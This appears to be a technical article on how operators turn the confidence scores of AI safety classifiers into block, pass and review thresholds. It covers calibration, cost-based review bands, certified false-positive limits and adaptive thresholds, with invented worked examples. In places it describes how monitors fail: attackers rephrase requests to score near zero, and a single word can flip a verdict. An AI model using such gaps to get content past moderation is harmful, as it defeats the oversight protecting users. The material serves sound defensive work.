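# Using the confidence scores of safety classifiers to set thresholds and direct review

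## What a safety classifier's score is and how it becomes a decision

A safety classifier is a model that reads a user's prompt, an assistant's response or the whole exchange and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The score, p, runs from 0 to 1. Companies that run chat assistants use these classifiers to screen more traffic than their staff could read. Their systems allow exchanges with low scores and block those with high scores. Many also escalate exchanges with scores in between, which means sending them to a stronger model or a person.

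A user might ask for the credit card details of a fictional character. The answer can't harm anyone, but the words look like attempted fraud. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues built variants of such a request from a prompt in the XSTest test set and revealed them piece by piece to four classifiers. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. One classifier might score the request at 0.04, another at 0.55 or 0.97. The operator has to decide in advance what happens at each of these scores, and that depends on what kind of number the score is.

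### Where the score comes from

Most safety classifiers today are guard models, language models that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. Like any language model, a guard model computes a raw value (a logit) for every token that could come next. The score needs only two of these values. If u is the logit of the token "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this formula to compare nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) builds a configurable filter on it. The division removes the effect of any probability the model gave to other tokens, so p depends only on the difference u − s. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 6 gives 0.998. Large differences in the logits are therefore compressed into the last hundredths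 of the scale.

The two tokens have to appear where the software looks for them. *OpenGuardrails* argues that nobody can tune the sensitivity of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen family, because its output begins with a text tag and the first token doesn't contain the verdict. That seems too strong, since Lek and colleagues report a calibration error for the same model, and they needed a probability to compute it. Their own classifier instead estimates how likely the text would be under each label, "unsafe" and "safe", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. The same S-shaped function then converts the difference into p, assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

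An activation probe needs much less compute because it is a small classifier that reads internal activations the monitored model already computes. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding what information a frozen model holds and where. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. A probe has to turn one vector per token into one number per text, and the researchers tried the mean, the maximum, the last token and several weighted averages before applying the S-shaped function. Their probes used about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor of similar quality. But single words could cause errors. One probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors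 as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the word "emergency" was removed.

A general-purpose language model can also state its confidence, either as a number or in words such as "fairly sure", which the operator must then convert to a number. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had fourteen generative models write out a probability for every allowed label. Language models generate such figures as text and often overstate them. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them.

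Repeated votes can also produce a score from a model that only gives verdicts. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of "unsafe" answers as the score. Five votes allow only six values, and fewer may occur in practice. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) resampled a guard model's reasoning five times per item, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed. Most items would therefore get a unanimous vote and a score of 0 or 1, whether the verdict was right or wrong. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead samples many possible continuations by the monitored model itself, with 128 of them as its reference. Its score describes how often that model would go wrong on a prompt, rather than how consistently a judge rates one text.

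Since 2026 vendors have also sold decision-only judges, which return label probabilities and no text. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, defines them as functions that take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one pass. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary language model performs the same operation when it scores a fixed set of answers, but decision-only judges are trained specifically for it. The best-studied example is Jev, made by TypeSafe. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, asked it whether a response contains "content that meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society" and took the probability of "true" as p. Jev's scores come in steps of 0.01, so an operator cannot set a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99. The scores are also not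 perfectly repeatable. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early studies, cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical second run.

None of these numbers is necessarily a true probability. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their comparison because outsiders can't tell what the scores mean. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that a guard model can give quite different scores to paraphrases of the same response, and that smaller models are less consistent.

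### Score, confidence and threshold

The higher the score p, the more strongly the classifier rates a request as harmful. Confidence is the score of whichever label the classifier chose, c = max(p, 1 − p), so it doesn't show which label that was. Requests with p = 0.04 and p = 0.96 both have a confidence of 0.96, though the classifier labels the first safe and the second harmful.

Vendors also use "confidence" for other quantities. Brom lists three formulas with that name. For a yes/no verdict with a top probability of 0.93, they give 0.93 (the probability itself), 0.86 (the probability rescaled so that 0.5 becomes zero) and 0.63 (one minus the normalised entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). With two labels, all three rank items in the same order, and a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on another. With three or more labels, the entropy formula can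 rank them differently. Brom says Jev's confidence field uses the rescaled formula, but Li and colleagues found no published formula for that field and used the top probability.

A threshold is the score at which the system's action changes. The simplest system has one threshold and blocks everything at or above it. Escalating some items to a stronger judge requires a second boundary. Lee and colleagues set a threshold of 0.93 on confidence, so responses that score from 0.07 up to 0.93 go to the stronger judge. This range is called the review band. A system like this is called a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute scores everything and a stronger judge sees only some of it. Under these settings, the credit card request passes at 0.04, goes to the stronger judge at 0.55 and counts as harmful at 0.97. If the request were harmful but scored 0.04, it would be a confident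 miss, which is a harmful item that the first stage passes with such high confidence that it never reaches the stronger judge.

The two boundaries need not be symmetrical. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, sends any other prompt to review when no label's probability exceeds 0.55, and allows the rest. The review rule works only because the classifier has more than two labels. With two, any prompt below 0.43 on "unsafe" would be above 0.57 on "safe", so no prompt would go to review.

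### Counting the errors

Four rates help describe the effect of a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which depends on the traffic and not on the classifier.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so precision measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in a live service. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe reached 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate on test sets in which half the items were positive (for them, high-stakes). Among 10,000 such items, it would flag 2,150 of the 5,000 positives and 50 of the 5,000 negatives, a precision of 98%. If only 1% of the 10,000 items were positive, the same probe at the same threshold would flag 43 items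 correctly and 99 wrongly, and precision would fall to 30%.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers measure how well a classifier's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, across all thresholds, with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

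Brom and Li and colleagues also apply the measure to confidence, where it gives the chance that a correct verdict has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Escalation relies on this difference in confidence. A classifier can do well on one version of the measure and less well on the other, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

Calibration concerns the values themselves. A classifier is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9, 90% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

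ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all verdicts in the bin. An invented example with 100 verdicts and three bins shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
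|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07. In the top bin, the classifier's confidence implies one wrong verdict in 50, but five are wrong. If the review band ends at 0.9, nobody will review those five, and the ECE does not show which bin they are in.

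A classifier can rank items perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose harmful and harmless items are equally common, and a classifier scores every harmful item at 0.40 and every harmless one at 0.10. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every item safe. It is then wrong about every harmful item with a confidence of 0.60 and right about every harmless one with a confidence of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 removes every error without changing the scores.

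Real classifiers also show that ranking quality and calibration can diverge, though less clearly. Lee and colleagues tested Jev on four sets of human-labelled responses. It had its lowest AUROC (0.954) and best ECE (0.014) on the harmfulness labels of WildGuardTest, and its highest AUROC (0.993) and worst ECE (0.045) on the refusal labels of XSTest. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since the XSTest set has 449 items and the WildGuardTest set has 1,609, and Brom notes that ECE comes out too high when bins hold few items. Liu and colleagues report a much wider gap for the guard model WildGuard, which reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on prompts containing jailbreak attacks. F1 measures decisions at one threshold rather than the whole ranking, but the implication for operators is similar, since a classifier can make good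 decisions and still have poorly calibrated confidence scores.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant that engineers fit on labelled data. For a yes/no classifier, this stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order. Na used it to reduce a small guard model's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. This kind of rescaling cannot improve a poor ranking, because it never moves a harmful item above a harmless one.

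Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score only measures how often verdicts with that score are correct. Among verdicts with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, about 3 in 100 are wrong, and the operator cannot tell from the score which ones they are.

### Three uses of the same scores

Operators use the distribution of scores to choose what action to take, what to escalate and what people should label, and these tasks have different requirements.

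When an operator sets the threshold by looking at labelled examples, scores that rank cases well near it are enough for choosing an action. The scores need to be calibrated when the operator calculates the threshold from how harmful false positives and false negatives are.

Escalation aims to use the stronger judge's time where it does the most good, usually by sending it the items with the lowest confidence. When Na's guard model escalated the least confident half of its cases, the error rate was 5.5% on the half it kept, compared with 17.2% on all cases. McKenzie and colleagues did not trust their probe's calibration enough to treat 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt, so they escalated the items closest to the median score. That is reasonable on test sets where half of the items are positive, but in traffic where harm is rare, the median would fall well within the harmless items and the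 stronger judge would spend its time on those. They advise against using the method in deployment.

Measuring errors requires yet another way of choosing what to label. If people label only what the cascade escalates, they learn a lot about the review band but miss the harmful content that passes with high confidence. Lee and colleagues therefore drew the 200 responses for their human audit from groups defined by two classifiers' verdicts: 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed, 60 that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, 40 on which Jev was uncertain, and 2 that Jev confidently flagged. This kind of sample deliberately over-represents groups where errors are likely. To estimate how much harm gets through overall, the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the traffic.

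## What decision theory and statistics say about thresholds

An operator who sets a threshold needs to know how likely an exchange with a given score is to be harmful. Like precision, this probability depends on both the classifier and the base rate. Statisticians separate the two by treating the scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for harmful exchanges and one for harmless ones.

### The score distribution as a mixture

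Let π be the base rate. Let f₁(p) be the density of scores among harmful exchanges, which describes how often they score close to p, and f₀(p) the density among harmless ones. The scores of the whole traffic then have the density

f(p) = π f₁(p) + (1 − π) f₀(p)

Dividing the harmful part of this sum by the whole gives the probability that an exchange with score p is harmful:

h(p) = π f₁(p) / f(p)

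The same relation is easier to read in odds:

h(p) / (1 − h(p)) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₁(p) / f₀(p)]

The likelihood ratio, f₁(p) / f₀(p), measures how much more often harmful exchanges get the score p than harmless ones do. The other factor depends only on the base rate.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 2,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. The classifier's scores fall into four bins.

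| Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Share of bin that is harmful | Share of all harmful | Share of all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 190 | 0.02% | 9.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 400 | 1% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 8,500 | 510 | 6% | 25.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 and above | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 45% | 0.06% |

The top bin holds 45% of the harmful exchanges and 0.06% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 750. The base rate gives odds of harm of 1 to 499. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which is the 60% in the table. The scores are poor estimates of these probabilities, since only 6% of the exchanges that score between 0.5 and 0.9 are harmful.

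In practice, the operator sees the number of exchanges in each bin but has no labels for most of them. If the lowest bin held 1,900 harmful exchanges instead of 190, a histogram of the scores would look the same. A distribution with nearly all its scores close to 0 or 1 shows that the classifier is decisive, but the operator needs labels to find out how often it is right.

### Correcting for the base rate

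Developers often calibrate classifiers on data in which half the items are harmful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a theorem that converts a probability that is correct at one base rate into the probability that is correct at another. For a score p that is calibrated on balanced data and a live base rate π, the formula is

p′ = π p / [π p + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

With p = 0.9 and π = 0.002, the numerator is 0.0018 and the denominator is 0.0018 + 0.0998, so p′ is about 1.8%. Fewer than one in fifty items with this score are harmful in the live service, compared with nine in ten in a balanced test set.

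The correction can also be reversed to find the score that matches a given probability of harm. At this base rate, an exchange is as likely to be harmful as harmless when its balanced-data score is 0.998, which in a guard model means a difference of about 6.2 between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". A score of 0.99 corresponds to only a 17% probability of harm. Jev's scores come in steps of 0.01, which are too coarse to mark the point of even odds.

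Elkan's theorem assumes that only the base rate differs between the test set and the live service. Harmful exchanges must have the same distribution of scores in both, and so must harmless ones. If the test set contains crude requests and real attackers write subtle ones, f₁ is different and the corrected probability is wrong. The score must also be well calibrated on the balanced data before the correction is applied. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's scores were far from well calibrated on jailbreak prompts.

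### The cost of each error

The four bins offer three possible thresholds for blocking.

| Threshold | Blocked | Of these, harmful | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 1,810 | 90.5% | 3.6% | 4.83% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,410 | 70.5% | 14.1% | 0.86% |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 900 | 45% | 60% | 0.06% |

To choose between them, the operator has to decide how bad a missed harmful exchange is compared with a false alarm. Elkan derives the threshold from the expected cost of each action. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F. Passing an exchange that is harmful with probability h has an expected cost of h × C_M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − h) × C_F. Blocking is the cheaper action when

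h ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the operator should block whenever the probability of harm is at least 1/51, or 1.96%. Harmful exchanges make up 1% of the 0.1–0.5 bin and 6% of the 0.5–0.9 bin, so the best of the three thresholds is 0.5. At that threshold, the classifier misses 590 harmful exchanges, at a cost of 29,500, and raises 8,590 false alarms, for a total cost of 38,090. The total would be 57,690 at a threshold of 0.1 and 55,600 at 0.9.

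This policy blocks the 0.5–0.9 bin even though 94% of its exchanges are harmless. Elkan gives a similar case from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The rule's 1.96% threshold applies to the probability of harm in live traffic. An operator who applied it to an uncorrected score would set the threshold much too low. For a score calibrated on balanced data, the equivalent threshold would be 0.91. Elkan also discusses learning methods that rank cases mostly correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For these, he recommends finding the threshold empirically, as the score at which the share of positive cases reaches the target. The comparison of the four bins above works the same way.

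The costs in the formula are hard to determine. Elkan shows how easily people get them wrong, using a well-known data set on German loans. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The table counts a lost profit as a cost in one cell but ignores it in another. Measuring every outcome against the same baseline avoids this mistake. Costs can also vary from item to item, just as payments vary in size. A missed insult is less serious than a missed request for help with a weapon, so a single cost of 50 for every miss is a simplification. An operator who has scores for separate categories of harm could set a different threshold for each.

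### The review band

Sending an exchange to a reviewer adds a third action. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and assigned separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (cases where the machine declines to decide). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, attribute Chow's rule to his 1970 paper. Under this rule, the machine should decline when the expected loss from its best automatic decision exceeds the loss from declining.

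For a safety classifier, suppose that a review costs C_R and always finds the right answer. Review is cheaper than passing when h × C_M > C_R, and cheaper than blocking when (1 − h) × C_F > C_R. The review band therefore runs from

h = C_R / C_M to h = 1 − C_R / C_F

With a review cost of 0.45 and the same error costs as before, the band covers probabilities of harm from 0.9% to 55%. The expected cost per exchange in each bin is as follows.

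| Score | Pass | Block | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.45 | Pass |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Review |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.45 | Review |
| 0.9 and above | 30.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Block |

The operator now spends 21,825 on reviewing 48,500 exchanges. The 190 harmful exchanges in the lowest bin still pass, at a cost of 9,500, and the top bin still produces 600 false alarms. The total cost falls 16%, from 38,090 to 31,925. The 190 confident misses now make up 30% of that total, and reviewing the whole lowest bin to catch them would cost 427,500.

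The band of probabilities in which the classifier declines to decide is lopsided because the two kinds of error have different costs. When both errors cost 1 and declining costs c, Chow's rule reduces to declining whenever the probability of harm lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this form of the rule and notes that the classifier doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. With c = 0.2, the classifier only has to place each item on the correct side of 0.2 and 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

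Mistakes close to those boundaries do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate rejection threshold for each class. For a safety classifier, this would mean tuning each end of the review band separately on labelled data instead of deriving both from one formula.

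The gain from review also depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. If reviewers miss a tenth of the harmful exchanges they see, they let through 40 in the 0.1–0.5 bin at a cost of 2,000, which cancels the saving from reviewing that bin. Reviewing the 0.5–0.9 bin would still be worthwhile. A stronger model also makes mistakes, so *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) escalates by delegation value, an estimate of how much the stronger judge would improve each verdict.

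### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators can't put a price on a review but know how many reviews their staff can handle. Franc and colleagues compared three ways of stating the problem, in which the operator sets a price for each review, caps the average loss from errors on unreviewed items, or caps the number of reviews. They proved that in all three cases the best policy is to rank items by the expected loss from deciding them automatically and review those above a cut-off. If too many items are tied at the cut-off, the operator picks among them at random.

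Suppose the staff in the example can review 10,000 exchanges. The expected loss per exchange under the best automatic decision is 0.94 in the 0.5–0.9 bin, 0.50 in the 0.1–0.5 bin, 0.40 in the top bin and 0.01 in the lowest. The staff should therefore review all 8,500 exchanges in the 0.5–0.9 bin and a random 1,500 from the 0.1–0.5 bin. They should not start with the highest scores, because the expected loss in the top bin is already fairly low with automatic blocking. Hiring more staff would reduce the expected loss by 0.50 for each additional review until the 0.1–0.5 bin runs out.

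Franc and colleagues point out that this policy needs only the correct order of the expected costs, not their exact values. This order differs from the order of the scores because it depends on the cost ratio and the probability of harm, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee it.

### Thresholds set on harmless traffic

An operator who can't estimate the base rate or the costs can instead set a limit on false alarms. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out the classical version of this approach, from Neyman and Pearson, which detects as many harmful items as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below a limit α. The best rule flags items whose likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ exceeds a cut-off, so a threshold on the score is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. If attackers have found a style of request that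 always scores close to 0, the ratio may be higher there than at 0.2, in which case no single threshold on the score is optimal.

In practice, the operator collects scores for harmless exchanges and sets the threshold at a high quantile, such as the score that only one in a thousand exceeds for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that this method is unreliable. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each and picked the lowest threshold that kept the observed false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better. By chance, about half of samples contain too few high-scoring harmless items, so the threshold comes out too low, and the operator cannot tell this from the sample. Li and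 colleagues had a similar problem when they set thresholds for a cascade, and they also replaced the point estimate with a confidence bound.

Tong and colleagues instead pick a slightly higher threshold, with a known risk of failure. They score n harmless items that the classifier has not trained on, sort the scores and set the threshold at the k-th lowest. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is then at most

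v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the accepted risk of failure.

The strictest available choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score in the sample. The sum then has a single term, and the condition becomes

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this requires n to be at least 2,995. The same number applies to an operator who has already fixed a threshold and wants to check it on fresh data. To certify a false positive rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 2,995 harmless items with no false alarms, or about 4,740 if the check allows one. With no false alarms, certifying a rate of at most 1% takes only 299 items, while certifying 0.01% takes 29,956.

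Harmless traffic is plentiful, but it still needs to be labeled. In a random sample of 2,995 exchanges from the example, about six would be harmful, and some of these would probably have the highest scores. An operator who assumed the whole sample was harmless and used its highest score as the threshold would set the threshold too high. The false positive rate would stay within its limit, but the classifier would miss more harmful exchanges.

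Auditors can use the same formula to certify recall, with harmful items in place of harmless ones. They need 29 harmful items, all of them flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 10% of harmful items. At a base rate of 0.2%, they would have to label about 14,500 randomly sampled exchanges to find that many. Sampling the traffic selectively could reduce this number.

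A limit on the false positive rate still holds when the base rate changes, because it depends only on harmless exchanges. However, it doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches any particular share of the harmful ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 comfortably meets a limit of 0.1% but misses 55% of the harmful exchanges.

### Learn-then-Test

Operators usually want to compare many thresholds and choose the best, but each comparison is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The method works for any error rate the operator can measure on labelled data, such as the false positive rate, the share of harmful items missed or the share of wrong verdicts among items that aren't escalated. This error rate is called the risk. The operator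 chooses a limit α for the risk and an accepted probability of failure δ, then follows three steps.

1. List the candidate thresholds. For each one, state the hypothesis that its true risk is above α.
2. Measure the risk of each candidate on labelled calibration data, and compute a p-value. This is an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk really were above α.
3. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the chance of even one wrong rejection at or below δ. Each rejected hypothesis certifies a threshold, and the operator may choose freely among the certified ones.

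The simplest procedure for the third step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing is usually more powerful. The operator orders the candidates from safest to least safe before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The operator doesn't need to divide δ, because the procedure can accept a threshold whose true risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

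For example, an operator with 10,000 harmless items and four candidate thresholds might want 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%.

| Threshold | False alarms | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.0125) | Fixed sequence (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0005 | Certified | Certified |
| 0.97 | 3 | 0.010 | Certified | Certified |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.029 | Not certified | Certified |
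| 0.93 | 6 | 0.13 | Not certified | Not certified, stop |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the threshold of 0.95, which catches at least as much harm as 0.97. The observed false-alarm rate at 0.93 is only 0.06%, but six false alarms in 10,000 items is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. The Bonferroni correction becomes much stricter as the number of candidate thresholds grows. With 1,001 candidates, it would certify only thresholds with no false alarms.

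Unlike earlier methods of this kind, Learn-then-Test does not require the risk to move in one direction as the threshold changes, and it can handle several limits at once. An operator who wants to cap both missed harm and false alarms tests pairs of thresholds, one for each end of the review band, and uses the larger of the two limits' p-values for each pair. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification (2021)* emphasises that the guarantee holds however poor the underlying model is. With a poor classifier, the certified thresholds are less useful, and there may be none.

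Pona and colleagues applied the method to a cascade with an activation probe as the first stage and a larger language model as the judge. They certified a limit on either the share of inputs escalated or the error rate. The operator can always meet an escalation limit by never escalating, but an error limit may be impossible to meet, in which case the procedure returns no policy. The error rate can also rise as the cascade escalates more, because the larger model sometimes changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. They therefore used a separate part of their data to decide the order in which to test the candidates.

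They used test sets in which half the items were positive. In live traffic, the choice of which risk to limit needs more care. If 0.2% of exchanges are harmful, a system that passes everything has an error rate of 0.2%, and Learn-then-Test would certify that it meets a 1% limit. The operator would have to limit the share of harmful exchanges missed instead, which brings back the problem of finding enough harmful items to test.

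The 95% in the guarantee refers to the draw of the calibration data. If many operators each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would certify a threshold whose risk is too high. The guarantee requires the calibration items to be independent draws from the same distribution as the future traffic, and it covers only the average risk over that traffic.

### Adjusting thresholds while the system runs

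*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to verify language models' answers using a fast, unreliable check and a slow, trusted one. The framework applies directly to moderation. Accepting an answer on the fast check alone corresponds to passing an exchange, and rejecting it corresponds to blocking.

They started with the best possible policy when the scores are calibrated. The policy minimises the share of items sent to the trusted check, plus λ₁ times the share of bad items accepted, plus λ₂ times the share of good items rejected. In terms of a calibrated probability of harm p, the cost of each action on one item is

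- review: 1
- pass: (λ₁ / π) × p
- block: (λ₂ / (1 − π)) × (1 − p)

The best policy takes the action with the lowest expected loss for each item. As p rises, the expected loss from passing the item rises and the expected loss from blocking it falls, so the policy has at most two thresholds, with review between them. This is Chow's band with the loss from a review set to 1. With λ₁/π = 111 and λ₂/(1 − π) = 2.2, it reproduces the example's band from 0.9% to 55%.

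Dividing by π means that Kiyani and colleagues penalise error rates, whereas Elkan penalises individual errors. If the base rate halves and λ₁ stays the same, Kiyani and colleagues' policy penalises each missed item twice as heavily and widens the review band. An operator who cares about the number of harmful exchanges that get through would have to lower λ₁ in proportion to the base rate.

The best policy takes the lowest-cost action for each item, so its average cost depends on how the scores are distributed. Kiyani and colleagues conclude that a useful check must be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that it often gives scores close to 0 or 1. A classifier that gave every exchange in the example a score of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated but worthless, because the lowest-cost policy would be to pass everything, at a cost of 100,000.

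The algorithm Selective Strong Verification needs neither calibrated scores nor a stable stream of items. The operator sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm adjusts one threshold for passing items and another for blocking them as verdicts come in from a trusted check. Suppose the target for missed harm is α. When the trusted check finds a harmful item that the current threshold would have passed, the algorithm tightens the threshold for passing by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size and q is the probability with which it sent that item to the trusted check. If the threshold would not have passed the harmful item, the algorithm loosens the threshold by ηα/q. These adjustments cancel out on average when the share of harmful items that the threshold would pass is exactly α. The threshold for blocking works the same way with harmless items.

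The algorithm also sends a small random share, q, of the confidently passed and blocked items to the trusted check. Otherwise, it might pass almost everything and never detect that many of its decisions were wrong. Dividing by q corrects for checking only a few of these items.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. The error rates settled close to their targets. On Sudoku, using the trusted check at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 trusted checks per puzzle, while the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87. The fast check alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in trusted checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the fast check was less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 trusted checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when the trusted check was used at every step.

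Errors were common in these tasks, so the algorithm had many to learn from. The guarantee is much weaker for harmful exchanges, which are rare. Kiyani and colleagues prove that each error rate stays below its target plus a margin. Part of this margin is √(2 ln(4/δ) / (N q)), where N is the number of items of the relevant kind and q is now the lowest rate of random checks. For the 2,000 harmful exchanges in the example, with δ = 0.05 and 1% random checks, this part alone is 0.66. With 10% random checks it is 0.21, and the operator would have to review about 95,000 exchanges from the lowest bin. A guarantee that the classifier misses no more than the 5% target plus 21% of harm has little practical use, although the actual miss rate may be much lower.

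The algorithm also uses only the score and controls only the average error rate, so it could meet its overall target for missed harm while missing nearly every example of one uncommon type. It treats the trusted check as correct by definition.

### When the traffic changes

Each method depends on the future resembling the past in a different way.

| Method | Harm becomes more common | Attackers write differently | Harmless traffic changes |
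|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold and review band | Wrong until the operator corrects for the base rate | Wrong | Wrong |
| Threshold set on harmless scores | Limit on false positives holds | Limit holds, but recall may fall | Limit may fail |
| Learn-then-Test on the overall error rate | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Selective Strong Verification | Holds within its margin | Holds within its margin | Holds within its margin |

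A shift in the base rate can abruptly change the best action for a bin. Suppose harmful exchanges in the example become twice as common and their scores keep the same distribution. The share of harm in the 0.1–0.5 bin rises from 1% to 1.98%, just above the cost threshold of 1.96%. An operator without reviewers should now block this bin, which raises the number of blocked exchanges from about 10,000 to about 50,000. With reviewers at 0.45 per exchange, the best action stays the same in all four bins.

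A change in how attackers write is harder to notice. Suppose the base rate stays at 0.2%, but attackers learn to rephrase half of the 900 harmful requests in the top bin so that they score below 0.1. Recall at a threshold of 0.9 drops from 45% to 22.5%, and the extra misses add 22,500 to the total cost. The false positive rate doesn't change. The lowest bin grows from 950,000 exchanges to 950,450, and the operator sees blocked exchanges fall from 1,500 to 1,050, which could equally mean that fewer people are trying to cause harm.

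## What the measured score distributions look like

The numbers in the example above are invented. Researchers have plotted the scores of real classifiers, almost always on labelled test sets, where they can see which confident verdicts are wrong.

### Nine guard models in 2024

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. They plotted histograms of confidence and reliability diagrams, which show the share of correct verdicts at each confidence level. On the 1,725 harmful and harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge gave less extreme scores.

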